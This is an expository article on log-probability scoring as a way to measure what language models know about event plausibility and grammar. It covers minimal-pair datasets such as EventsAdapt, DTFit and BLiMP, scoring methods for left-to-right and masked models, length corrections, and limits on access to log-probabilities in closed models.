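# Log-probability scoring as a measure of what language models know about plausibility

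## Language models, sentence probability and prompting

Log-probability scoring tests what a language model has learned from text by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. A standard example is the pair "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both are grammatical and contain the same words, so a difference in probability cannot come from one having rarer vocabulary. Nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies, so the model's ranking of this pair matches how the world usually works if it gives the first sentence the higher probability.

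If a language model gives the more plausible of two sentences a higher probability, that could be luck, but a consistent preference over several hundred pairs is harder to explain as luck. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) uses a systematic preference for descriptions of plausible events over implausible ones as its working definition of event knowledge. "Preference" here means only that one sentence gets more probability than another, and plausibility means how well a described event fits the way the world usually works. The method is attractive because it doesn't require asking the model anything. This is also the source of its main difficulty, because the probabilities concern text, and people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen.

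### Tokens, distributions and logarithms

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, software picks one continuation from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

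Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split more. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but 27 tokens, and "Trägheit" (inertia) alone takes three.

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a longer stretch of text. The same example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, after "all" is added to the opening, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text continues "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing the multiplication through the final token gives the probability of the whole sentence.

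These products shrink quickly. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, calculate the probability of "I want English food" with a simple model that counts word pairs in 9,332 queries about restaurants. The probability of this four-word sentence is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. Over a long enough text, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent, which is called numerical underflow. Logarithms solve the problem because adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. The natural logarithm of 0.000031 is about −10.4.

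A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token or a sentence. It is zero for a certain outcome and negative for any other, so a value closer to zero means the text was more expected. The probability score is the sum of the token log-probabilities over a sentence or a chosen part of it. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones whatever they describe. This is one reason testers compare sentences of matched length.

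All this assumes a model that reads from left to right, as most current ones do. Some older models, such as BERT (2018), instead fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so they need a substitute score.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and prompts

A model gets its probabilities from pretraining. It repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what this could teach. A model trained to continue "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" can learn that all three are flowers. A model trained on many texts in which "The professor said that" is followed by "he" can come to associate professors with men. Both examples matter for plausibility because the process that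 could teach a model that nannies tutor boys does not separate facts about the world from the habits of writers.

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers or other instructions (Jurafsky and Martin), which makes it better at doing what users request. This matters for scoring because the extra training changes the model's parameters, and with them the probability it assigns to every sentence. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) examines the size of this effect in Mistral, Falcon and MPT, which all exist in both versions. The three models date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters each. By 2026 the largest models had many trillions, so what holds for these three may not hold for later models.

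A prompt is a text that a user gives a model to get it to do something. The model responds by predicting tokens. If a prompt asks who wrote "The Origin of Species" and ends with a marker that an answer comes next, a good model will put high probability on "Charles", and then on "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions with their answers. A zero-shot prompt states the task without any solved examples.

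Kauf and colleagues wrote several zero-shot prompts about plausibility. One shows the two nanny sentences, numbered, and asks "Which sentence is more plausible?", with 1 or 2 as the permitted answers. Another shows a single sentence and asks for a rating from 1 to 7. The model's answer to an explicit question like these is a prompted judgment. For every prompt except the rating scale, the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "1" and "2", as continuations of the prompt, instead of having the model write a reply. Scoring and prompting can therefore both use next-token probabilities, but scoring uses the probabilities of the words in the sentence itself, while prompting uses the probabilities of possible answers to a question about the sentence.

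### Where minimal pairs came from

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Psychologists tested people on closely matched sentences long before anyone scored such sentences with a neural network. *Category Mistakes Electrified* recounts an early experiment by Kutas and Hillyard in which participants read sentences one word at a time. Some sentences ended in a word that made no sense, such as "socks" instead of "butter" in "He spread the warm bread with socks". The odd endings produced a larger N400, a negative brain wave that peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

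Later experiments were subtler. Bicknell and colleagues, in *Effects of Event Knowledge in Processing Verbal Arguments* (2010), had people read sentences in which a mechanic or a journalist checked either brakes or spelling. All four combinations are grammatical and possible, but people read faster just after the noun when it suited the person doing the checking, and the N400 differed at the noun itself. Separate norming studies ruled out a direct link between the two nouns, such as "mechanic" and "brakes", as the explanation, so readers were combining the person with the verb. Word association could also be mistaken for event knowledge when language models are tested.

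Warren and McConnell distinguished impossible events from merely strange ones, a distinction that also carries over. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* describes their eye-tracking study, in which people read about a man using a strainer to drain thin spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it. The impossible event, blackmailing spaghetti, disrupted reading immediately, while the effect of blow-drying it appeared somewhat later. Psycholinguists now widely accept that readers use knowledge of events to update their expectations as a sentence unfolds; *Event Knowledge Modulates Real‐Time Mental Representations of Object State‐Change*, from January 2026, starts from that premise.

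For language models, the tradition began with grammar. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs, a type of network that processes text one word at a time, on whether they give more probability to "are" than to "is" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". A model that simply follows the nearest noun, "cabinet", gets this wrong. The language models of the time did poorly on the harder sentences of this kind, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal. But Gulordava and colleagues, in work reviewed in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), soon found high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian with LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction.

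Comparing two verbs after the same opening works only if the opening contains what decides between them. "Most students have ever lived here" is ungrammatical because "most" does not permit "ever", but it differs from "No students have ever lived here" at the first word, so the two share no opening. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences. They generated about 350,000 pairs from templates and also had human participants choose between the sentences in a pair.

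Marvin and Linzen, following earlier work by Lau and colleagues, point out that no probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some of them must fall below any threshold. Comparing the two sentences in a pair requires no threshold. Average performance on ordinary text can't replace these comparisons, because difficult cases are rare in ordinary text. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison in which the model that was slightly better at predicting text overall made three times as many errors on difficult verb agreement.

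Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to a benchmark for English grammar, *BLiMP*, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Twenty people checked a sample from every set, and their majority choice agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues noted that sentence probability can stand in for acceptability only if the tester controls other influences on it, such as length and choice of words. This condition applies to all later work too. Comparable collections followed in 2021 for Chinese (CLiMP) and German (DistilLingEval), and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses all three.

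Tests of event plausibility keep the grammar constant and change the plausibility, as in the nanny pair. The grammar researchers had tried to keep plausibility out of the comparison. Marvin and Linzen used separate templates for living and non-living subjects to avoid producing "the apple laughs", while Warstadt and colleagues tolerated occasional strange sentences because both members of the pair would be equally strange.

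### EventsAdapt and DTFit

Two sets of English sentences recur in this research. EventsAdapt has 391 items adapted from a 2020 neuroscience study by Fedorenko and colleagues. The items were made by swapping the two participants in an event. DTFit has 395 pairs of sentences that differ in the object.

| Materials | Pairs | Example | The altered event is |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventsAdapt, one participant inanimate | 128 | The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | mostly impossible |
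| EventsAdapt, both participants animate | 129 | The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | unlikely |
| EventsAdapt, reversible controls | 134 | The cheerleader kissed the quarterback / The quarterback kissed the cheerleader | just as plausible |
| DTFit | 395 | The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | less typical |

The swap in EventsAdapt keeps the words identical, so a model has to distinguish who did what to whom. Each item also has passive versions. "The laptop was bought by the teacher" puts the laptop first and is still plausible, which makes it possible to test whether a model's preference depends on the event or only on the order of the nouns.

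Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people online to rate how plausible the sentences were, from 1 to 7, and kept the data of 658. The ratings support the division in the table. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap between two sentences, the average gap was 0.78 for pairs with an inanimate participant and 0.38 for pairs with two animate ones. One filter removed anyone whose ratings did not separate the plausible from the implausible inanimate items by at least one point. This is a sensible way to exclude careless raters, but it also almost guarantees a near-perfect human score on those items, which affects later comparisons between models and people on them.

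Vassallo, Chersoni and colleagues introduced DTFit in *Event Knowledge in Sentence Processing* (2018). They extracted verbs and objects from a corpus of Flickr photo captions, supplied a typical person for each pair (a mason for "build house"), and then replaced the object to get an atypical event (the mason builds a snowman). Their first release had 656 combinations of person, verb and object. Native speakers answered questions like "how common is it for a mason to build a house?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

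DTFit tests how typical an event is, which differs slightly from whether it is plausible, since actors do sometimes win battles. Its paired sentences also contain different words, such as "award" and "battle", whose different frequencies can affect the scores. EventsAdapt avoids this problem by using the same words in both sentences of a pair.

### Accuracy on pairs

The usual measure on such materials is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence gets the higher score. Kauf and colleagues scored people the same way, averaging the ratings for each sentence and counting a pair as correct if the plausible one had the higher average. Guessing would give 50% on average, and would rarely give more than about 59% with 129 pairs or 55% with 395 pairs, so even a modest score can show that a model is doing better than chance. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between the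 two scores, so a pair counts the same whether the plausible sentence wins narrowly or easily. The reversible controls have no right answer and so no accuracy. They show whether the two sentences get similar scores when both events are about equally plausible.

The chance level depends on the form of the question. In one prompt from the 2024 study by Kauf and colleagues, the model answers yes or no to whether each sentence in a pair is plausible, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Random answers would earn credit 25% of the time, and answering "yes" to everything would score zero. A score of 46% is therefore well above chance on that prompt, but slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on the prompt that asks for a choice between two sentences.

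### Reading the probability or asking for a judgment

A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in a pair, or ask the model which sentence is more plausible. The two methods can disagree even though both use the same network, as Hu and Levy (2023) explain in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. In the earlier example, a tester can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The tester can also quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. A model that performed the prompted task perfectly would produce the same distribution both times, but nothing in its training guarantees this. The prompt tests both whether the model has learned the pattern and whether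 it can report on it, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure of either.

There are also reasons to use prompting. A sentence's probability depends on other things besides plausibility, such as how common its words are and how many tokens it has. A prompt can ask about plausibility directly, and an instruction-tuned model might then ignore the other factors, a possibility that Kauf and colleagues raised in 2024 and then tested. Prompting is also how most people use these models.

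The central question is therefore whether a model's probabilities measure its knowledge of plausibility better than its answers do. This matters in practice because testers can always ask a model questions, but they can read its probabilities only if the developer exposes them. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before their 2023 paper was accepted.

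## How a sentence is scored and two sentences compared

To score a sentence, a tester splits it into tokens with the model's own tokeniser and runs the model over them. The tester then reads the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Adding the logarithms gives the probability score:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

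The tokens are w₁ to wₙ, and the vertical bar means "given". The software feeds the model the finished sentence instead of having it generate text. At each position, the software looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, however unlikely that token is. The tester scores the other sentence in the pair the same way, and the one with the higher total counts as more plausible. Kauf and colleagues scored their plausibility pairs this way in 2024.

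### A worked example

The table below shows the scores for the nanny pair. The probabilities are invented, and each word or full stop counts as one token. The running total is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities.

| Plausible sentence | Probability | Running total | Swapped sentence | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.0 | The | 0.05 | −3.0 |
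| nanny | 0.0004 | −10.8 | boy | 0.003 | −8.8 |
| tutored | 0.0005 | −18.4 | tutored | 0.0001 | −18.0 |
| the | 0.3 | −19.6 | the | 0.3 | −19.2 |
| boy | 0.02 | −23.5 | nanny | 0.0005 | −26.8 |
| . | 0.3 | −24.7 | . | 0.3 | −28.0 |

The plausible sentence's log-probability is higher by about 3.3. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so the plausible sentence is about 27 times as probable as the swapped one. Both are very improbable, and even the plausible one has a probability of only about 2 in 100 billion.

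The swapped sentence is more probable until the last noun. "Boy" is a more common word than "nanny", and in this example it is 7.5 times as probable after the opening "The". The verb narrows the gap, because "tutored" is 5 times as probable after "The nanny" as after "The boy". The last noun is 40 times as probable in the original sentence as in the swapped one, so the overall ratio is 5 × 40 / 7.5, or about 27.

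### The first word and the full stop

A left-to-right model has no text from which to predict the first word of a sentence. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, solved this for GPT-2 by putting the model's start-of-text marker before the sentence and leaving the marker out of the score. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (November 2026) did the same for the left-to-right models in *BLiMP-RO*, a test of Romanian grammar. Without a marker, the first word goes unscored. This makes no difference to the nanny pair, where both sentences start with "The", but it can change the result when the first words differ, as in "No students" and "Most students".

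The sum should also include the log-probability of the full stop. Without it, the score for "The boy tutored the nanny" includes the probability of every continuation, such as "The boy tutored the nanny's son", which describes a much more plausible event.

### Sums, averages and corrections for length

The nanny sentences have six tokens each, so it doesn't matter whether the tester compares sums or averages. The averages are −4.12 and −4.67 per token. Some researchers use perplexity, the exponential of the negative average, where lower is better. The perplexities here are about 62 and 107. Perplexity always ranks two sentences in the same order as the average. Others report surprisal, the negative of the log-probability, as Katz (2026) does in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*.

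Summed and average log-probabilities can rank two sentences differently when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Suppose one sentence has six tokens and a total of −24, and the other has eight tokens and a total of −28. The six-token sentence has the higher sum, but the eight-token sentence has the higher average (−3.5 against −4.0).

This can happen when the tokeniser splits a word. In a left-to-right model, a split word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so splitting does not in itself make the word less probable. If "nanny" took two tokens with probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.8, the product would still be 0.0004 and the plausible sentence would still total −24.7. The average would improve from −4.12 to −3.53, because the same total would be divided by seven tokens instead of six. An average can therefore favour a sentence just because the tokeniser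 split one of its words. Splitting "nanny" would raise the average of both sentences in the nanny pair, but in a pair like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", splitting the object could raise the average of only one.

Dividing by the number of tokens can also overcorrect for length. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) measured the negative log-probability at each position in a sentence for GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019. It was by far the highest for the first words and fell as the context grew. The total therefore grows less than proportionally with the number of tokens, and dividing by that number favors long sentences too much. Machine translation systems often divide instead by ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6 for n tokens, which grows more slowly than n. For the invented totals of −24 and −28, this gives −16.7 and −17.6, so the six-token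 sentence again scores higher.

In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) proposed a score of this slower-growing kind for minimal pairs. They found that it reduced length bias in Chinese, Japanese and English grammar tests.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, also corrects for how common the words are. It takes the sentence's log-probability, subtracts the log-probability its tokens would have if each occurred independently at its usual frequency, and divides by the number of tokens. Popa and colleagues used it for every model they tested. They note that an earlier comparison of whole-sentence scores found that SLOR best predicted people's acceptability ratings. A drawback of SLOR is that it needs token frequencies, ideally from the model's own training text. For the models they had not trained, Popa and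 colleagues estimated the frequencies from Romanian Wikipedia and a sample of web text.

None of these corrections can change which sentence in the nanny pair scores higher, because both sentences contain the same tokens, so every correction subtracts the same amount from each score and divides by the same number. The corrections can matter for DTFit, where the two objects may differ in frequency and in number of tokens.

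Corrections are also a poor substitute for matched pairs. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) tested how well scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are not paired. The average and SLOR did best, but no score exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The same models chose correctly in about 80% of matched pairs.

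### Which words to count

A tester can also score only part of a sentence. Hu and Levy compared only the final word in DTFit pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", because the sentences in each pair are identical up to the object. In a left-to-right model, the shared opening adds the same amount to both totals, so scoring the whole sentences would give the same difference, apart from any difference in the full stop's score.

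In swapped pairs, the choice of which words to score can reverse the result. With the invented probabilities for the nanny pair, scoring only the verb favours the plausible sentence by a factor of 5, and scoring only the last noun favours it by a factor of 40. Scoring everything up to and including the verb favours the swapped sentence by a factor of 1.5.

The last noun gives the largest difference, but part of it comes from "boy" being a more common word than "nanny". The whole-sentence sum counts both nouns in both sentences, so much of this frequency effect cancels out. Scoring a single word therefore works best for pairs that share an opening and have critical words of similar frequency, and scoring the whole sentence is safer when the same words appear in a different order.

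### Adding a context sentence

Some events are plausible only in a particular situation. Kauf and colleagues give the example "She had a little beak", which makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary" but not after "The girl was cute". The tester should put the context in front of the test sentence but sum the log-probabilities of only the test sentence's tokens. If the sum included the context's tokens, it would also reflect how likely the context is.

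In other tests the context stays the same and the ending changes. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what grammatical constructions mean. One of its contexts is "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", and the model must score "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" higher than the version ending in "Nancy". The shared context adds the same amount to both sums, so including it doesn't affect the comparison.

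Even a shared context can change which sentence scores higher, however, because it changes the probabilities of the words that follow. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) put the same prefix before both sentences of grammatical minimal pairs, lengthened it step by step, and found that the models' preferences did not always hold. A test without context therefore measures the preference in only one setting.

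The context can also be a fixed phrase that states the property under test. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammar with rare words, scores each sentence alone and again after "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" to see whether naming the property changes how hard the pairs are. Katz supplies a task description and a rating scale as context and scores only the digit that would follow, so the score is a prompted judgment.

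### Models that fill in masked words

BERT and similar models fill in masked words, so they don't produce a chain of word-by-word probabilities whose logarithms can be added up. Salazar and colleagues evaluated the usual substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester hides one token at a time, reads the probability of the true token given all the others, and adds the logarithms. The nanny sentence takes six runs of the model, one for each hidden token. Salazar and colleagues also trained a version that estimates the total in a single run, with a small loss of accuracy.

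A masked model's total is not the probability of the sentence. Salazar and colleagues illustrate this with "San Francisco". GPT-2 gives "San" a log-probability of −7.749 and then gives "Francisco" −0.944, for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa, a masked model, gives "San" −0.006 with "Francisco" visible and "Francisco" −1.000 with "San" visible, for a total of −1.006. The two models give "Francisco" similar probabilities after "San", about 39% for GPT-2 and 37% for RoBERTa. The totals differ because GPT-2's includes the low probability that a text begins with "San", while RoBERTa's reflects only how well each word fits the other.

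When used to judge plausibility, a pseudo-log-likelihood puts less weight on how often people mention something and more on whether its parts belong together. It also lets the model use words that come later in the sentence, which helps with some grammar tests. Salazar and colleagues found that BERT chose "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs", while GPT-2 chose the version with "has". On BLiMP as a whole, RoBERTa scored up to 3.9 percentage points higher than GPT-2.

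### The problem with split words

Kauf and Ivanova showed that the original pseudo-log-likelihood gives inflated scores to words of several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the tester hides only "so", the other two pieces are still visible, and few words other than "souvenir" end in "uvenir". Each piece is easy to predict from the others, so the word gets a high score even in a sentence where a souvenir is implausible.

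The effect was large enough that, in EventsAdapt, sentences with more tokens got better scores from BERT, even though longer sentences should be less probable on average. BERT's tokenizer splits about 20% of the words in EventsAdapt, and RoBERTa's splits about 40%.

The fix is to hide the later pieces of the word as well. BERT predicts "so" with all three pieces hidden, "uven" with "so" visible, and "ir" with "so" and "uven" visible. The score for the word then works much like a left-to-right score, although the model can still use the words on either side. Hiding every piece of the word each time penalised split words too heavily. The fixed score also agreed better with GPT-2's scores for the same sentences. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge one remaining weakness, which is that the number of hidden pieces reveals how many tokens the word has.

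On BLiMP, the repair raised the smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7% and BERT's from 84.2% to 84.7%. The changes are small because BLiMP's pairs are closely matched. In a swapped plausibility pair, both sentences contain the same words, so the inflation gives neither an unfair advantage. However, a split word then lowers the score very little wherever it appears, so the comparison depends mostly on the other words.

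Popa and colleagues used the repaired version in 2026 for their masked Romanian model. The original is still in use, and Oba and Sugawara cite it for the masked models in *CxMP*.

### Other kinds of model

T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5 (2022), have one part that reads text and another that writes it. In pretraining, T5 learned to restore missing stretches of text, each marked by a numbered placeholder called a sentinel token. To get the probability of "arrow" from Flan-T5, Hu and Levy gave it "The archer released the" followed by a placeholder, then read the probability that the writing part would fill the gap with "arrow". To score a whole sentence, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and added up the log-probabilities of the original words. Because the placeholder replaces the whole word and the model writes the word's pieces in order, this should avoid the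 inflation that Kauf and Ivanova found in BERT.

Diffusion language models typically start with a row of masks and fill it in over several steps. The order can vary, so there is no single chain of probabilities as in a left-to-right model. But these models still give probabilities for masked tokens, so a tester can calculate a pseudo-log-likelihood.

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of score for models trained to fill in masks as well as to continue text. It masks either one token or six at a time, starting from the token being scored, and reports whichever setting does better on each task. Choosing the setting after seeing the results slightly inflates the model's scores. The paper's reason for the extra masks is that a single mask may make split words look less probable than they are. Kauf and Ivanova measured the opposite in BERT, so masking may not affect split words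 the same way in every model.

Syntactic language models produce a sentence together with a tree that shows its grammatical structure. A sentence can have many possible trees, so its probability is the sum of its probabilities with each tree. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) uses a separate parser to propose 300 trees for each sentence and adds up the model's probabilities for them. This sum can only underestimate the sentence's probability, because it omits the trees the parser did not propose. Comparing two sentences this way is fair only if the parser finds the likely trees equally well for both.

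### What "model-agnostic" covers

Kauf and colleagues describe log-probability scoring as model-agnostic, which is true of the test materials and of the rule for choosing between two sentences. The same pairs work for base and instruction-tuned models, without a prompt tailored to each. Oba and Sugawara wanted this property because small models often struggle to interpret a prompt, and their models ranged from small ones trained on about as much text as a child encounters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Katz also points to a widely used evaluation program that applies this type of scoring to hundreds of benchmarks.

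Scores from different models are not directly comparable. GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a score of −8.7 and RoBERTa gives it −1.0, but this does not show that RoBERTa has learned more about the city. Even among left-to-right models, tokenisers split words differently, which makes per-token averages hard to compare. Researchers therefore compare models by their accuracy on sentence pairs.

Accuracy can still reflect the scoring method. In *CxMP*, the masked model RoBERTa-large scored 0.674, while Pythia-410m, a left-to-right model of similar size with five times as much training data, scored 0.544. Oba and Sugawara suggest that learning from context on both sides may help a model connect form with meaning. But they scored RoBERTa with a pseudo-log-likelihood and Pythia with a length-normalised log-probability, so part of the 13-point gap may come from the scoring method. The method probably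 does not explain all of it, since Kauf and Ivanova gained only about one point on BLiMP by repairing the score.

### Closed models

All these methods need the probability a model assigns to text that the tester supplies. Anyone who can download a model's weights can run it and read every probability, but the companies that run closed models limit which probabilities users can see.

Hu and Levy scored three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models before the company restricted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI gave no access to token probabilities for its chat models.

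OpenAI's developer documentation now lists an option for chat models that returns the log-probability of each output token. This covers text the model has just written, but the nanny test needs the probability of a sentence the tester wrote. Sending only "The" and asking for the most likely next tokens would probably not return "nanny", which has a probability of 0.0004 in the invented example, because the list is short (20 tokens in the requests that users have posted on OpenAI's forum). A chat model also normally answers a message instead of continuing it, so the probabilities would be for a reply to "The".

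Access also varies between models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page says that support for its options can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models. Most of the details come from users on OpenAI's forum. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not offered log-probabilities for its reasoning models since o1-preview, and GPT-5 did not have them either. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4-mini.

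As a result, research on probability scores tends to use smaller, open models. In 2026, Popa and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write most of their Romanian pairs, but the largest model they scored has nine billion parameters.

Oba and Sugawara also tested a closed model, GPT-5, but had to prompt it because they could not get its probabilities. They labelled the two texts A and B in random order and told the model to choose the one with the higher likelihood, judging each text as a whole. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. Oba and Sugawara treat GPT-5's result as an approximate upper bound for the open models. But GPT-5 was prompted and Llama was scored from its probabilities, so the gap between their results could come from the models, the methods or both.

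## What plausibility is and how it relates to sentence probability

Log-probability scoring uses the probability of a sentence to measure the plausibility of the event it describes. Whether this works depends on what plausibility is and on what makes one sentence more probable than another.

### Plausibility and its neighbours

Plausibility is easy to confuse with typicality, possibility, conceivability, truth and grammaticality. An event can be unusual without conflicting with anything people know about the world. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of event descriptions for *Shades of Zero*, including one about baking a cake. The typical place to bake a cake is an oven. *Shades of Zero* classes baking one in an air fryer as improbable, but this is hardly implausible, because an air fryer blows hot air around food much as some ovens do.

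All impossible events are implausible, but some implausible events are possible. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible because a freezer removes heat. A boy tutoring a nanny is implausible but possible, and it must happen occasionally.

Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible but conceivable, because a story could include a magic freezer that bakes cakes. Baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable, because a sigh has no inside. People recognise this difference when they sort events into categories, but they rate both kinds of event as about equally unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hu and colleagues found an average likelihood rating of 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones. Likelihood ratings therefore can't show whether a model should rank the freezer above the sigh.

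Plausibility also differs from truth. "The nanny tutored the boy" is plausible even if the nanny never did, and a true news report can describe a very implausible event. Text also contains many false statements. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked at the output of Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext had extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the false claims may come from fantasy or mistaken authors, and others from sentences that the program misinterpreted, such as denials.

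The standard example for grammar is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Noam Chomsky published in 1957. It is grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse order, but it describes nothing anyone could conceive of. Conversely, "The nanny tutor the boy" is ungrammatical but describes a plausible event.

### What researchers asked people

Researchers check models against human ratings, which depend on the question raters are asked. For EventsAdapt, Kauf and colleagues asked to what extent each sentence was "plausible, i.e., likely to occur in the real world". For DTFit, Vassallo and colleagues asked how common an event is, such as an actor winning an award, on a scale from "very atypical" to "very typical".

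The DTFit question takes the actor as given and asks what actors do. The EventsAdapt question covers the whole event, including how often such people and things occur together. Wearing a spacesuit is very typical of astronauts, but the event is rare because few people are astronauts. The raters probably didn't take either question literally. For example, most actors never win an award, yet "The actor won the award" is the typical sentence in its DTFit pair.

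Both questions are about events, whereas a base model learns to estimate how likely someone is to write the sentence.

### The probability of a message

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* gives a formula that connects the probability of a sentence to what people want to say:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the sentence, m is a message (the content someone wants to express), and g is 1 if they word the message grammatically and 0 if they make an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. The message probability P(m) is the probability that someone would express this content. P(g | m) is the probability that they word it grammatically (for g = 1) or make an error (for g = 0), and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the resulting sentence is s.

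The formula becomes useful with six assumptions:

- Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and each grammatical sentence has exactly one message. To make this work, the framework counts the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are different messages.
- Most wordings are grammatical, so the probability of an error, ε, is small.
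- The value of ε doesn't vary much from one message to another.
- A sentence is not surrounded by much more probable messages that a slip could turn into it.
- Messages that would take many errors to turn into the sentence are not so probable that they outweigh the nearer ones.
- In a minimal pair, the messages one error away from the ungrammatical sentence have a total probability that is a roughly constant multiple of the intended message's probability.

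Under these assumptions, almost all the probability of a grammatical sentence comes from its own message, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). An ungrammatical sentence gets most of its probability from people who meant to express a nearby message and made a mistake, so its log-probability is about log P(m) minus a roughly constant penalty for the error. If both sentences in a pair have the same message, P(m) cancels and only the penalty remains. This is why grammar researchers can compare the probabilities of the two sentences even though probability and grammaticality are different.

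The paper illustrates this with the eight strings that come from combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. People on Earth write about one particular moon much more often than about several, so a message about that moon is more probable. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because the more probable message outweighed the effect of the grammatical error.

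### Three predictions and their tests

The framework predicts that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a grammar pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. The relationship should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. The paper tested this on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. It used four base models, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for English and smaller versions of both trained on Chinese text. The two log-probabilities correlated strongly, and the correlation generally fell as the difference in meaning, estimated with a separate model, grew.

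However, this is a weak test. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so their scores would correlate under almost any account of sentence probability. Sentences that differ more in meaning also probably share fewer words.

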